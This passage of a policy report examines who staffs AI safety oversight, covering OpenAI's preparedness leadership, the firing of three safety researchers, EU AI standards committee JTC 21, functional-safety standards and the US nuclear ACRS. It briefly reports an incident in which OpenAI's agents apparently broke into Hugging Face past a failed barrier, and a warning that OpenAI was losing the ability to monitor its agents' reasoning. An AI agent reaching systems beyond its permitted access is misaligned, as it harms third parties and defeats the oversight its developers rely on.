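OpenAI's hiring is best documented for its head of preparedness, who leads its work on catastrophic risks. The first was Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor who works on machine learning. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning and gave the job to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Quiñonero Candela stepped down in the spring of 2025 and announced that he had become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications.

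OpenAI later advertised the post at $550,000 a year plus equity. In February 2026 Altman gave it to Dylan Scandinaro, whom he called "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere". Mint's *'Things to move fast'* (2026) reports that Scandinaro came from Anthropic's technical staff and had earlier managed work on artificial training data at Google DeepMind. He had also worked at Everyday Robots, a company whose robots moved among office workers. A safety job there would be a borderline case under the counting rule, but Mint doesn't report that he held one.

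There have been three heads of preparedness in less than three years, with a gap of most of a year before the third. None has practitioner experience on record. The turnover may matter as much as their backgrounds, because nobody can learn how a system's protections decay over years of ordinary use if they hold the job so briefly.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July and moved its senior people into other teams. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI all report to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Scandinaro has stayed to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

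Jain in turn reports to Amelia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended this arrangement as a way to give safety staff an earlier say in how the company builds and launches models. An earlier say helps because changing a design is usually easier than adding protections afterwards. The drawback is that one executive now answers for both research progress and the safety work that may slow it down.

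### Experts on weapons and experts on accidents

AI companies do consult specialists from other fields when assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Specialists wrote OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge, which include questions on how to fix problems in laboratory work. The Safety Advisory Group can ask independent experts for an opinion, and OpenAI accepts that they may not be experts on AI. The company evidently values practical experience, since in December 2025 it also announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

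But these people study misuse. A chemist who checks whether a chatbot would explain how to make nerve gas is thinking about someone who wants to cause harm. A process safety engineer at a chemical works thinks mostly about corroded pipes, tired operators and alarms that someone switched off after repeated false alarms. Both may have chemistry degrees, and a company that hired only the chemist could truthfully say that it employs "chemical safety experts".

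The Hugging Face incident was more like an industrial accident. No outsider asked OpenAI's agents to break in. The company had relied on a barrier that failed, and it later concluded that it shouldn't depend on that kind of barrier alone. It now uses several layers of protection, as safety engineers routinely do.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority because it preferred to keep attacking its own safeguards to see whether they held. A plant operator would probably have questioned that choice, because drills test the people as well. A drill shows, for instance, whether the engineer on call at night knows how to halt a training run and feels free to do so without waking a manager. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers set up urgent alerts that reach an on-call person and pause a run automatically, but someone from a control room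 would also want to know when the people on call had last practised.

OpenAI's rules for changing its own procedures have a similar gap. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, the Safety Advisory Group and top executives can propose amendments. So can the heads of safety systems, preparedness, information security, compliance and legal affairs. Nobody on that list has the specific job of preventing accidents in the industrial sense, though the head of safety systems might see that as their role.

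### When technical staff disagree

The people who test a model are often the first to notice a problem with it, so it matters what happens when they object. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. OpenAI also has a formal policy for raising concerns. A dispute in autumn 2026 strained relations between OpenAI and its safety staff.

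OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes the company really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

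OpenAI, by contrast, said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details, though according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. An employer may have good legal reasons to say little about a dismissal, but without more detail outsiders can't tell which account is right.

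After losing their jobs, the three addressed a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. They feared that their former colleagues would now be less willing to disagree openly. That would be a problem for the committee, whose members have other careers and depend on staff to bring them bad news. Hiring practising safety engineers wouldn't solve it, because an engineer with 25 years at a refinery could be dismissed as easily as Korbak was.

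In November OpenAI began placing outside assessors inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they come from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and work under protocols that cover discussions with employees and how disputes are settled. Because they have another employer, the assessors may find it easier than OpenAI's own staff to criticise the company. But all four organisations specialise in studying AI models, so the arrangement does not add experience from other hazardous industries.

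### Government testing institutes

Government testers are more independent still, but they have less power than the companies' own executives. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models with the companies' cooperation. It had no legal power to block a release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluates frontier models, including abilities that could threaten national security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also employs engineers who investigate why buildings collapse, so CAISI could find people who know how to reconstruct an accident within its own parent agency.

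In practice, the US government has had some say over releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 after getting official approval, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal authority of the three, because the AI Act lets the Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

Christiano's career shows how closely the institutes and the companies are connected. He worked on evaluating frontier models at CAISI and its predecessor, and he remains a senior technical adviser there while serving on OpenAI's committee. The OpenAI Foundation says that, to avoid a conflict of interest, he takes no part in CAISI's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations. OpenAI therefore has a director who knows how the government tests models, but CAISI can no longer use him for evaluations, the work he knows best.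 One career can't show how the rest of CAISI is staffed, but the same thing is likely to happen again as long as companies and governments recruit from the same small group of AI researchers.

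## Who writes AI standards?

The AI Act also sets requirements that companies can't change. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or the supply of electricity, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. But the Act describes these duties in general terms. For instance, it requires the risk that remains after all precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't explain how a company would show this. Standards committees write the details, and one might expect engineers to sit on them.

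These committees produce consensus standards, technical documents that interested parties agree on under published procedures. Most are voluntary. Some European standards are called harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, the law presumes that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

### From the Commission's request to legal effect

The European Commission starts the process by requesting a standard. In May 2023 it sent a request on AI to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. They gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. The first deadline was April 2025, and a second request moved it to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

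Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany. Each national body runs a "mirror committee" that agrees the country's position, and a delegation with a vote takes that position to JTC 21's plenary meetings. Five working groups draft the standards. Their members speak only for themselves and their employers, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

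When a draft is ready, the national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment. They then take a formal vote, after which only small changes are possible, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. The Commission checks the finished text against the AI Act and its own request and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

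The first AI standard to reach that stage was EN 18286, which covers quality management, the procedures by which a company controls its design work, testing and records. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For example, if a firm that sells AI software to control a waterworks' pumps follows EN 18286, an inspector who doubts its quality management has to prove that it falls short. If the firm ignores the standard, it may still be complying with the law, but it has to show that itself.

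Most firms will prefer the first option, so the people who write the standard largely decide what the law means in practice. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. If so, one safety engineer among the writers could significantly influence the standard.

Seven European Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and review drafts, but they don't write any of the standards. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content once the standard meets the legal conditions.

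Outsiders have recently lost some of their influence. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts. The same measures let a draft skip the national bodies' formal vote if its public enquiry is favourable, and the committee leaves any comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The enquiry is the main chance for a plant engineer without a seat to comment. If she points out that a draft ignores what happens when a customer modifies the equipment, the committee might agree with her and still publish the draft unchanged.

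### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else was in a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whose involvement was clear from others' posts, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles.

It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and the other 29 fall outside these groups. Most European industrial firms had one representative, but Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four. One expert recalled realising that seven people from seven countries who voiced much the same opinion all had the same line manager.

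The study's sample is incomplete. The Commission put the committee's membership at more than 200 in January 2025. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries attended a plenary meeting in Stavanger that May, and over 1,000 more sat on national mirror committees. If the committee has 300 members, the study found fewer than half of them. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that self-reporting skewed its results, but consultants may be overrepresented because they have more to gain than civil servants from advertising a committee seat.

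The larger problem for this report is that the study records people's employers but not their occupations. DEKRA, a company that inspects vehicles and machinery, had two people on the list, who could be experienced safety engineers or public affairs staff. A consultant might advise chemical plants on their protection systems or banks on their paperwork. As with the EU's Advisory Forum, the counting rule therefore can't give a figure for JTC 21.

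National committees that publish their membership have the same limitation. Industry holds more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, and only two of the 89 British members come from civil society.

The committee held its four-day Stavanger meeting at Havtil, the authority that regulates safety on Norway's offshore oil platforms. Havtil's staff include people who inspect hazardous installations.

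### The Commission's reply and the Ombudsman's inquiry

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society was much better represented than in work on other product safety laws.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She opened an inquiry in September 2025 and asked the European Commission how many members represented each interest. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official statistics, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. But it cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities,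 academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

This and the study could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. A self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on the questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted the same person under consultancies. The Commission didn't give the response rate, and the results are on a platform that the public can't access. The questionnaire also asked members how familiar they were with health and safety considerations, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Those answers might be the nearest thing to a count of safety expertise on JTC 21, though someone can be familiar with safety without having worked in it.

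Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, which include publishing members' affiliations and declaring conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that a ban on conflicts would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of much-needed expertise. That is a fair objection to a ban, but publishing members' names and employers wouldn't exclude anyone.

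Anjinho closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to press them for more openness and made several suggestions, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, so the membership list may well stay private.

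### An argument about the word "risk"

One dispute suggests what a safety engineer might have added. ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI, SC 42, which wrote a standard on how organisations should manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Some companies wanted Europe to use it for the AI Act, but the European Commission refused. In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, a company could weigh harm to the public against its own lost profits.

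An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged this definition in SC 42 until JTC 21 looked at it. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the European work on quality management by more than a year. The definition was one cause, and another was that the standard deals with how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates products.

Safety engineers have had a different definition of risk for decades. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for standards committees on writing about safety, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. Someone who used that definition every day would probably have noticed the problem early. Adopting it wouldn't have solved everything, since the guide's definition of harm doesn't mention discrimination or other breaches of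 fundamental rights.

### What it costs to take part

JTC 21 has plenty of volunteers, but too few of them know both AI and how to draft standards. According to ETUC, Commission officials at the committee's November 2025 plenary blamed its delays largely on a shortage of technical experts. Two months earlier, the committee had told EU governments that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards.

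Taking part in standards work is expensive and time-consuming. Members usually pay a fee to their national body and cover their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi, who follows the work for ETUC, said that taking part in meetings and pulling together everyone's comments was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. A technology company can treat all this as a business expense, because a standard close to its existing procedures will be cheaper to follow.

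The case for taking part is weaker for the refinery engineer from the EU's call for experts. Her employer buys AI rather than sells it, so it gains little from the wording of a standard on quality management for AI providers. She could take part in her own time, but working groups meet during the day and the work goes on for years.

The EU subsidises some participants. It funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers across all kinds of standards. Their average yearly grants range from €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. They can't vote, but they have influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, and the consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).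 Another EU programme, StandICT, pays individual experts. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists one of its fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor for EN 18286.

None of this money is reserved for safety engineers, though a trade union could nominate a plant worker and an engineer could apply to StandICT as an individual. The committee has drafted a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but ETUC's list of its projects in December 2025 included no equivalent for safety engineers.

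Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. If applied strictly, this would make it hard for a harmonised standard to require an AI provider to employ a qualified safety engineer. Functional-safety standards, by contrast, call for a company to show that the people doing safety work are competent.

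The refinery engineer's experience of hazard studies would probably be most useful for JTC 21's planned catalogue of risks. Members had set aside early contributions to it to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to the catalogue in 2026.

### Committees where safety engineers write the rules

Safety engineers write AI standards, mostly for AI inside machines. Functional safety is the engineering of control and protection systems that bring equipment to a safe state when something fails. A simple example is the separate switch that shuts the inlet valve of a petrol tank. The basic standard for these systems, IEC 61508, comes from the IEC subcommittee SC 65A.

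Functional-safety experts worked with SC 42 on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions published in January 2024. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional-safety standards, but those standards aren't enough for Classes II and III. For Class II, engineers can identify other properties and methods that would make the system acceptable, but for Class III they can't.

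For the petrol tank, a small model with a few inputs might be Class I, because an engineer can check every response it gives. A neural network that reads the petrol level from a camera image might be Class II, and a large language model that controls when the valve shuts would probably be Class III. The report also distinguishes between uses, because a model that shuts the valve itself needs far stronger evidence than one that only suggests which switch a technician should test next.

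A technical report contains no requirements, so SC 42 and SC 65A set up a joint working group to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that does. They planned it in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and worked examples.

The American engineering society SAE and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics in Europe, run a joint group on AI in aviation, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. Aircraft makers, equipment suppliers and regulators take part. In 2021 the group published a list of reasons why existing approval methods don't fit machine learning. For example, engineers normally trace each piece of aircraft software back to a written requirement, but nobody can do this for a single number inside a neural network. The group then started on a recommended practice, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for models that finish their training before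 installation in an aircraft.

The car industry finished its document sooner, with ISO publishing ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. Simon Burton, who led the work, is a former director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, so he counts as a former practitioner under the counting rule. The document extends two older standards. One deals with faults, such as a broken sensor, and the other with systems that work as designed but still aren't good enough, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian behind a large umbrella. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full international standard, and ISO withdraws it after six years at most unless a committee turns it into a more permanent document.

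The knowledge involved is often very practical. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, May 2026) presents the conclusions of an SAE congress panel with members from the car industry, robotics and safety engineering. It warns that a model trained on high-resolution simulated images will fail if the real vehicle has a cheaper camera. The panel wants engineers to keep hazard analysis and layered protection, and to extend them to cover training data and performance that drifts over time.

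These committees are also subject to commercial interests. ISO's working groups take experts nominated by national bodies, SAE's members take part as individuals, and EUROCAE normally requires participants' organisations to be members. In all three, most participants need an employer to pay for their time, and that employer is often a manufacturer that will have to follow the resulting standard. A safety engineer from a car company brings experience of real failures but also works for a business with an interest in cheaper tests.

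### Do these standards reach general-purpose models?

These standards mostly weren't written for general-purpose models. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to a language model if a manufacturer builds it into a safety-related system in a car, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies if an engineer wants to use one in a protection system. Neither was written for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public. The methods in both start from a particular machine, but a general-purpose model isn't tied to one. JTC 21's standards are also mainly about high-risk systems.

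Formal standards bodies may be poorly suited to writing rules for frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that these bodies should stick to well-established problems and leave newer technical questions to faster-moving partners, such as industry groups and government testing institutes. Their case study was bias in language models. People disagree more about what counts as fair than about what counts as harm in an accident, so the conclusion may apply less well to accidents. But if they are right, the committees with the most safety engineers will be among the last to deal with frontier models, after AI specialists have written the first rules.

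### The American limit of one third

A US rule could have settled part of the argument about JTC 21. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write consensus standards, and under its *Essential Requirements* the group that votes on a standard should have a balance of interests. A committee sorts its members into categories, typically producers, users and people with a general interest, such as academics and consumer advocates. No category should hold more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard.

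On a safety committee of 24, manufacturers could therefore have at most eight seats, and would need support from customers or independent members to pass anything. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, went through this process. It requires the developer of a self-driving vehicle to produce a safety case.

ANSI's limit covers only American National Standards, so it doesn't apply to JTC 21. If all 54 company employees in the JTC 21 sample worked for AI producers, they would make up 38% of the sample, slightly over the limit. But some of their companies mainly buy AI, and ANSI would count those as users. The consultants would be harder to classify, since they don't have to disclose their clients.

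The limit, like the balance requirement for federal advisory committees, doesn't guarantee any occupation a seat. The engineers who know a product best usually work for the company that makes it, so they would have to compete with its lawyers and managers for the producers' eight seats.

### Who wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI?

The EU AI Act provides for a voluntary code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, can use to show that they comply with the Act until harmonised standards exist. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote the drafts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups.

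Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald, who studies AI at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the interview study, was a vice-chair of that group. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the work on how companies govern themselves. The AI researcher Nuria Oliver led the work on transparency and copyright, with a law professor as co-chair. None of these chairs has practitioner experience on record.

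Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions before drafting began. Model developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that the developers would do most of the work. But the chairs kept control of the text, and Meta refused to sign the code.

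Under the code's chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models should identify what could go wrong, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents. This work is familiar to the refinery engineer. Even without a research record, the engineer could have applied to take part as an independent expert and commented on each draft, along with hundreds of other people.

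## How does nuclear regulation bring in people who have run plants?

Before a commercial nuclear reactor can be licensed in the United States, a committee of outside experts must review the application, and about half of its members used to run reactors or keep them safe. This committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), advises the five commissioners who head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the Atomic Energy Act requires it to advise them on the hazards of existing and planned reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate.

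### Why Congress made the committee's advice public

The committee dates from 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set up a group under the physicist Edward Teller to assess reactor hazards. Teller later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop" (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*).

In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee privately told the Atomic Energy Commission that it didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit anyway, and refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. Congress knew about the report only because the commissioner who voted against the permit had told them.

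The following year, Congress wrote the committee into law. It required the committee to review every application for a commercial reactor and to publish its reports unless they contained secret information. The Atomic Energy Commission had objected that publicity would make the experts less frank. Congressional staff replied that the experts were unlikely to change their findings just because their reports were public.

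Today, NRC staff first check an application against the regulations and draft a safety evaluation. The committee reads the draft, questions the staff and the company, and writes a report on whether the plant as a whole is safe. The staff then make the changes the committee recommends or explain in writing why not, and the commissioners settle any dispute. The commissioners can reject the committee's advice, but the public will know if they do, which was not the case in 1956.

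Companies have changed their designs in response to the committee's concerns. In 1959 the committee wouldn't call a new type of reactor in Piqua, Ohio, safe without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 2020 it identified several possible problems with a small reactor designed by NuScale. One was that boron, which absorbs neutrons, could become diluted in the cooling water and let the chain reaction restart. NuScale dealt with these problems in its next application, and the committee recommended approval.

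The committee reported that the NRC had fully adopted, or would fully adopt, about 85% of its recommendations from the 2023 fiscal year, and the rest in part. That percentage doesn't show how much the recommendations mattered, and many reviews produce none. The NRC has issued six early permits for reactor sites since 2000, and the committee asked for further work on only one. It wanted the staff to be more explicit about the danger from explosions on the Mississippi River, where ships and barges carry cargo past the site.

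### Advising on a new rule

The committee also reviews the NRC's rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rule that combined 17 changes to how it regulates reactors, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Committee members had discussed parts of it with NRC staff in closed sessions over the previous six months, which gave them a chance to influence the text before the public saw it. They sent their formal advice to the chairman on July 24, about three weeks after the proposal came out, but the public can't tell from that letter what they changed.

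The ACRS letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), supports the proposal overall but describes possible gaps in detail. The NRC wants developers to calculate how much radiation would reach the edge of the site if most of the safety equipment failed. The lower the dose, the less they would have to study local earthquakes and floods. The committee pointed out, for example, that the draft guidance covers a loss of cooling but doesn't make clear whether developers must also consider a surge in the chain reaction when the emergency shutdown fails. In some very small reactors, such a surge could be much worse than a loss of cooling.

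The committee also commented on the NRC's assumption, in its draft guidance, that any reactor complying with its main licensing regulations would have enough independent layers of protection. The committee agreed that this was true of large water-cooled reactors, because the NRC had based those regulations on experience of running them. A reactor cooled by molten salt might fail in ways the NRC had not considered when writing the regulations, so the committee suggested that the developer would need to assess the layers separately.

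The committee also warned that the NRC had made so many changes so quickly that some might contradict each other. It asked the staff to look for contradictions during the public comment period, but didn't request a reply to its letter.

### Counting the members

The committee says it needs a balance of expertise, including in plant operations and "human factors in reactor operation", meaning how people work with the equipment and make mistakes. Its list also includes accident analysis, fuel, earthquakes, digital controls and probabilistic risk assessment (ACRS, 2026).

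The table applies the counting rule to the ten biographies in *ACRS Membership* on the NRC's website in August 2025. The last column shows who was still on the committee in January 2026.

| Member | Background | Category | Still a member in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Halnon | Systems engineer, operations manager and executive; held two senior reactor operator licences | Former practitioner | Yes, as chair |
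| Walter Kirchner | Licensed reactor operator on a nuclear-powered merchant ship, then Los Alamos National Laboratory | Former practitioner | Yes |
| Matthew Sunseri | Nuclear engineer at the Comanche Peak plant, later chief executive of Wolf Creek's operating company | Former practitioner | Yes |
| Craig Harrington | 23 years at Comanche Peak, then an industry research institute | Former practitioner | Yes |
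| Thomas Roberts | 36 years in the US naval reactor programme, the last 12 as director of reactor safety | Former practitioner | Yes |
| Vesna Dimitrijevic | Risk assessments for reactor designs and working plants | Borderline | No |
| Robert Martin | Safety analysis of reactor designs | Borderline | Yes |
| David Petti | Research on nuclear fuels and materials at a national laboratory | No such experience on record | Yes, as vice chair |
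| Vicki Bier | Professor of risk analysis | No such experience on record | No |
| Scott Palmtag | Professor who models reactor cores, formerly in industry | No such experience on record | Yes |

Five of the ten are former practitioners. Sunseri counts because he started out as an engineer working on the construction, start-up and operation of a plant; being a chief executive would not be enough to qualify him. Roberts counts as a safety engineer, whether or not he ever operated a reactor, because he was the principal adviser on reactor safety at the naval programme's headquarters.

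Dimitrijevic and Martin are harder to classify. Both spent decades on the kind of analysis that safety engineers do, but it is unclear from their biographies whether either was responsible for keeping a particular plant safe. Including them would raise the total to seven. On the other hand, Kirchner graduated in 1969 and worked as an operator only at the start of his career, whereas Halnon spent much of his at power stations.

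By January 2026, Bier and Dimitrijevic had left and Annie Kammerer had joined. Kammerer specialises in earthquake hazards and risk analysis for nuclear plants, and runs the nuclear power branch at US Army headquarters, according to NRC (2026). She is another borderline case. The committee still had nine members in November. If they are the same nine, five are former practitioners, compared with none of the 40 members of the UN AI panel.

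The former practitioners also hold most of the senior posts. Halnon chairs the committee, and Kirchner, Roberts and Sunseri lead its three subcommittees, on new reactors, safety standards and plant operations. Halnon has led the committee's work on Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan that its owner wanted to restart. At a public meeting in September 2025, members discussed cracks in the plant's steam generator tubes, and people from Michigan phoned in to raise concerns. The committee found the restart plan sound but advised the NRC's staff on how to deal with the cracking.

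Human factors may be a gap, because none of the biographies lists it as a specialism. A former operator knows a lot about how a tired crew behaves on a night shift, but may not know how to test whether a new control room would help the crew.

### Could someone still working at a plant join?

The NRC advertised for one new member in the spring of 2026, and applications closed on July 30. Suppose a nuclear plant shift manager with 25 years of experience thought about applying.

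The general criteria of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would suit an engineer who has run a nuclear plant better than the EU's demand for "proven scientific impact" would suit a refinery engineer. In its Federal Register notice, *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee*, the NRC sought people with extensive experience in nuclear safety, a distinguished record, and the ability to solve complex problems and work well on a committee. It explicitly welcomed people from industry as well as academics, laboratory scientists and regulators. Applicants were to list any publications in their CVs, but the NRC set no minimum number.

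The technical requirements would be harder for her to meet. The NRC wanted a member who knew about new coolants, advanced fuels and materials that can withstand high temperatures, and a shift manager at an ordinary water-cooled plant might know little about any of these. Bailey (2026) told the commissioners in *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member* that the committee's executive director had asked for this combination because its only specialist in advanced fuels planned to leave in May 2027. The description fits Petti, so the NRC was probably replacing a laboratory scientist rather than a former operator. Two other members' terms also end in mid-2027, and their successors could come from a different background.

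She would also have to spend about 100 days a year on the committee, or two days a week. The NRC paid committee members about $70,000 each on average in the 2023 fiscal year. It's hard to see how she could do this work while running a shift. Kammerer joined while still working for the Army, so a full-time job doesn't always rule out membership, but the Army is part of the federal government and, unlike a plant's owner, doesn't depend on the NRC for a licence to sell electricity.

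Conflicts of interest are another obstacle. Members can have ties to the nuclear industry, but the NRC considers how often those ties would keep them from taking part. It may require new members to sell shares or give up contracts and research grants. If the shift manager's employer owned several reactors, she might have to sit out many of the discussions where she would be most useful.

These conditions probably explain why the committee has former practitioners but no obvious current ones. Halnon and Sunseri are independent consultants, and Roberts has retired from the naval programme. They have time to serve and fewer conflicts of interest, but their experience of daily plant work becomes more dated the longer they serve.

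### Executive Order 14300

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum required by law. He also ordered that the committee's reviews of permits and licences focus on issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy".

The Trump administration's main complaint in *Executive Order 14300* (2025) was that the NRC had almost stopped the growth of nuclear power. Only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The president accused the NRC of trying to protect people from very remote risks while ignoring the harm of having too little nuclear power, including to national security. He wanted to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. He gave no separate reason for cutting the committee.

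The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) had already recommended that the committee focus on new and important safety issues and merge meetings that covered the same topics. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had also complained that the committee's reviews were long and often repeated the staff's work.

The industry doesn't want to abolish it, however. At a House Energy Subcommittee hearing in June 2026, the institute's head, Maria Korsnick, who once ran operations for a large fleet of reactors, called it "a needed body". The former NRC commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield said he had valued its second opinion on difficult technical questions, according to the subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*. Both thought it could do its job with a narrower focus.

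Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the cut "completely inappropriate and counterproductive". He said in GovExec's *DOGE reorganization of nuclear regulator prompts concerns* that the committee had added members and expertise to deal with new reactor designs, and would now have to lose people and ignore some issues just as the applications arrived.

Bowen and colleagues found that the committee's reviews took up about 3% to 11% of the time needed to license new reactors, so the available figures don't support the idea that it was a major cause of delay. The eight combined construction and operating licences issued since 2000 took an average of 85 months, including two and a half months for the committee's review. Companies also spend money preparing for the committee's questions, but nobody has published how much. Meserve is a former chairman of the NRC and may favour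 its institutions, but the dates come from the agency's own records.

Bowen and colleagues agree that the committee needn't review the tenth copy of a reactor as thoroughly as the first. But unlike the administration, they want the committee itself to decide which applications to skip, because the commissioners have less technical expertise and would rely on staff who might prefer to avoid criticism. The commissioners may also worry about their jobs, since Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

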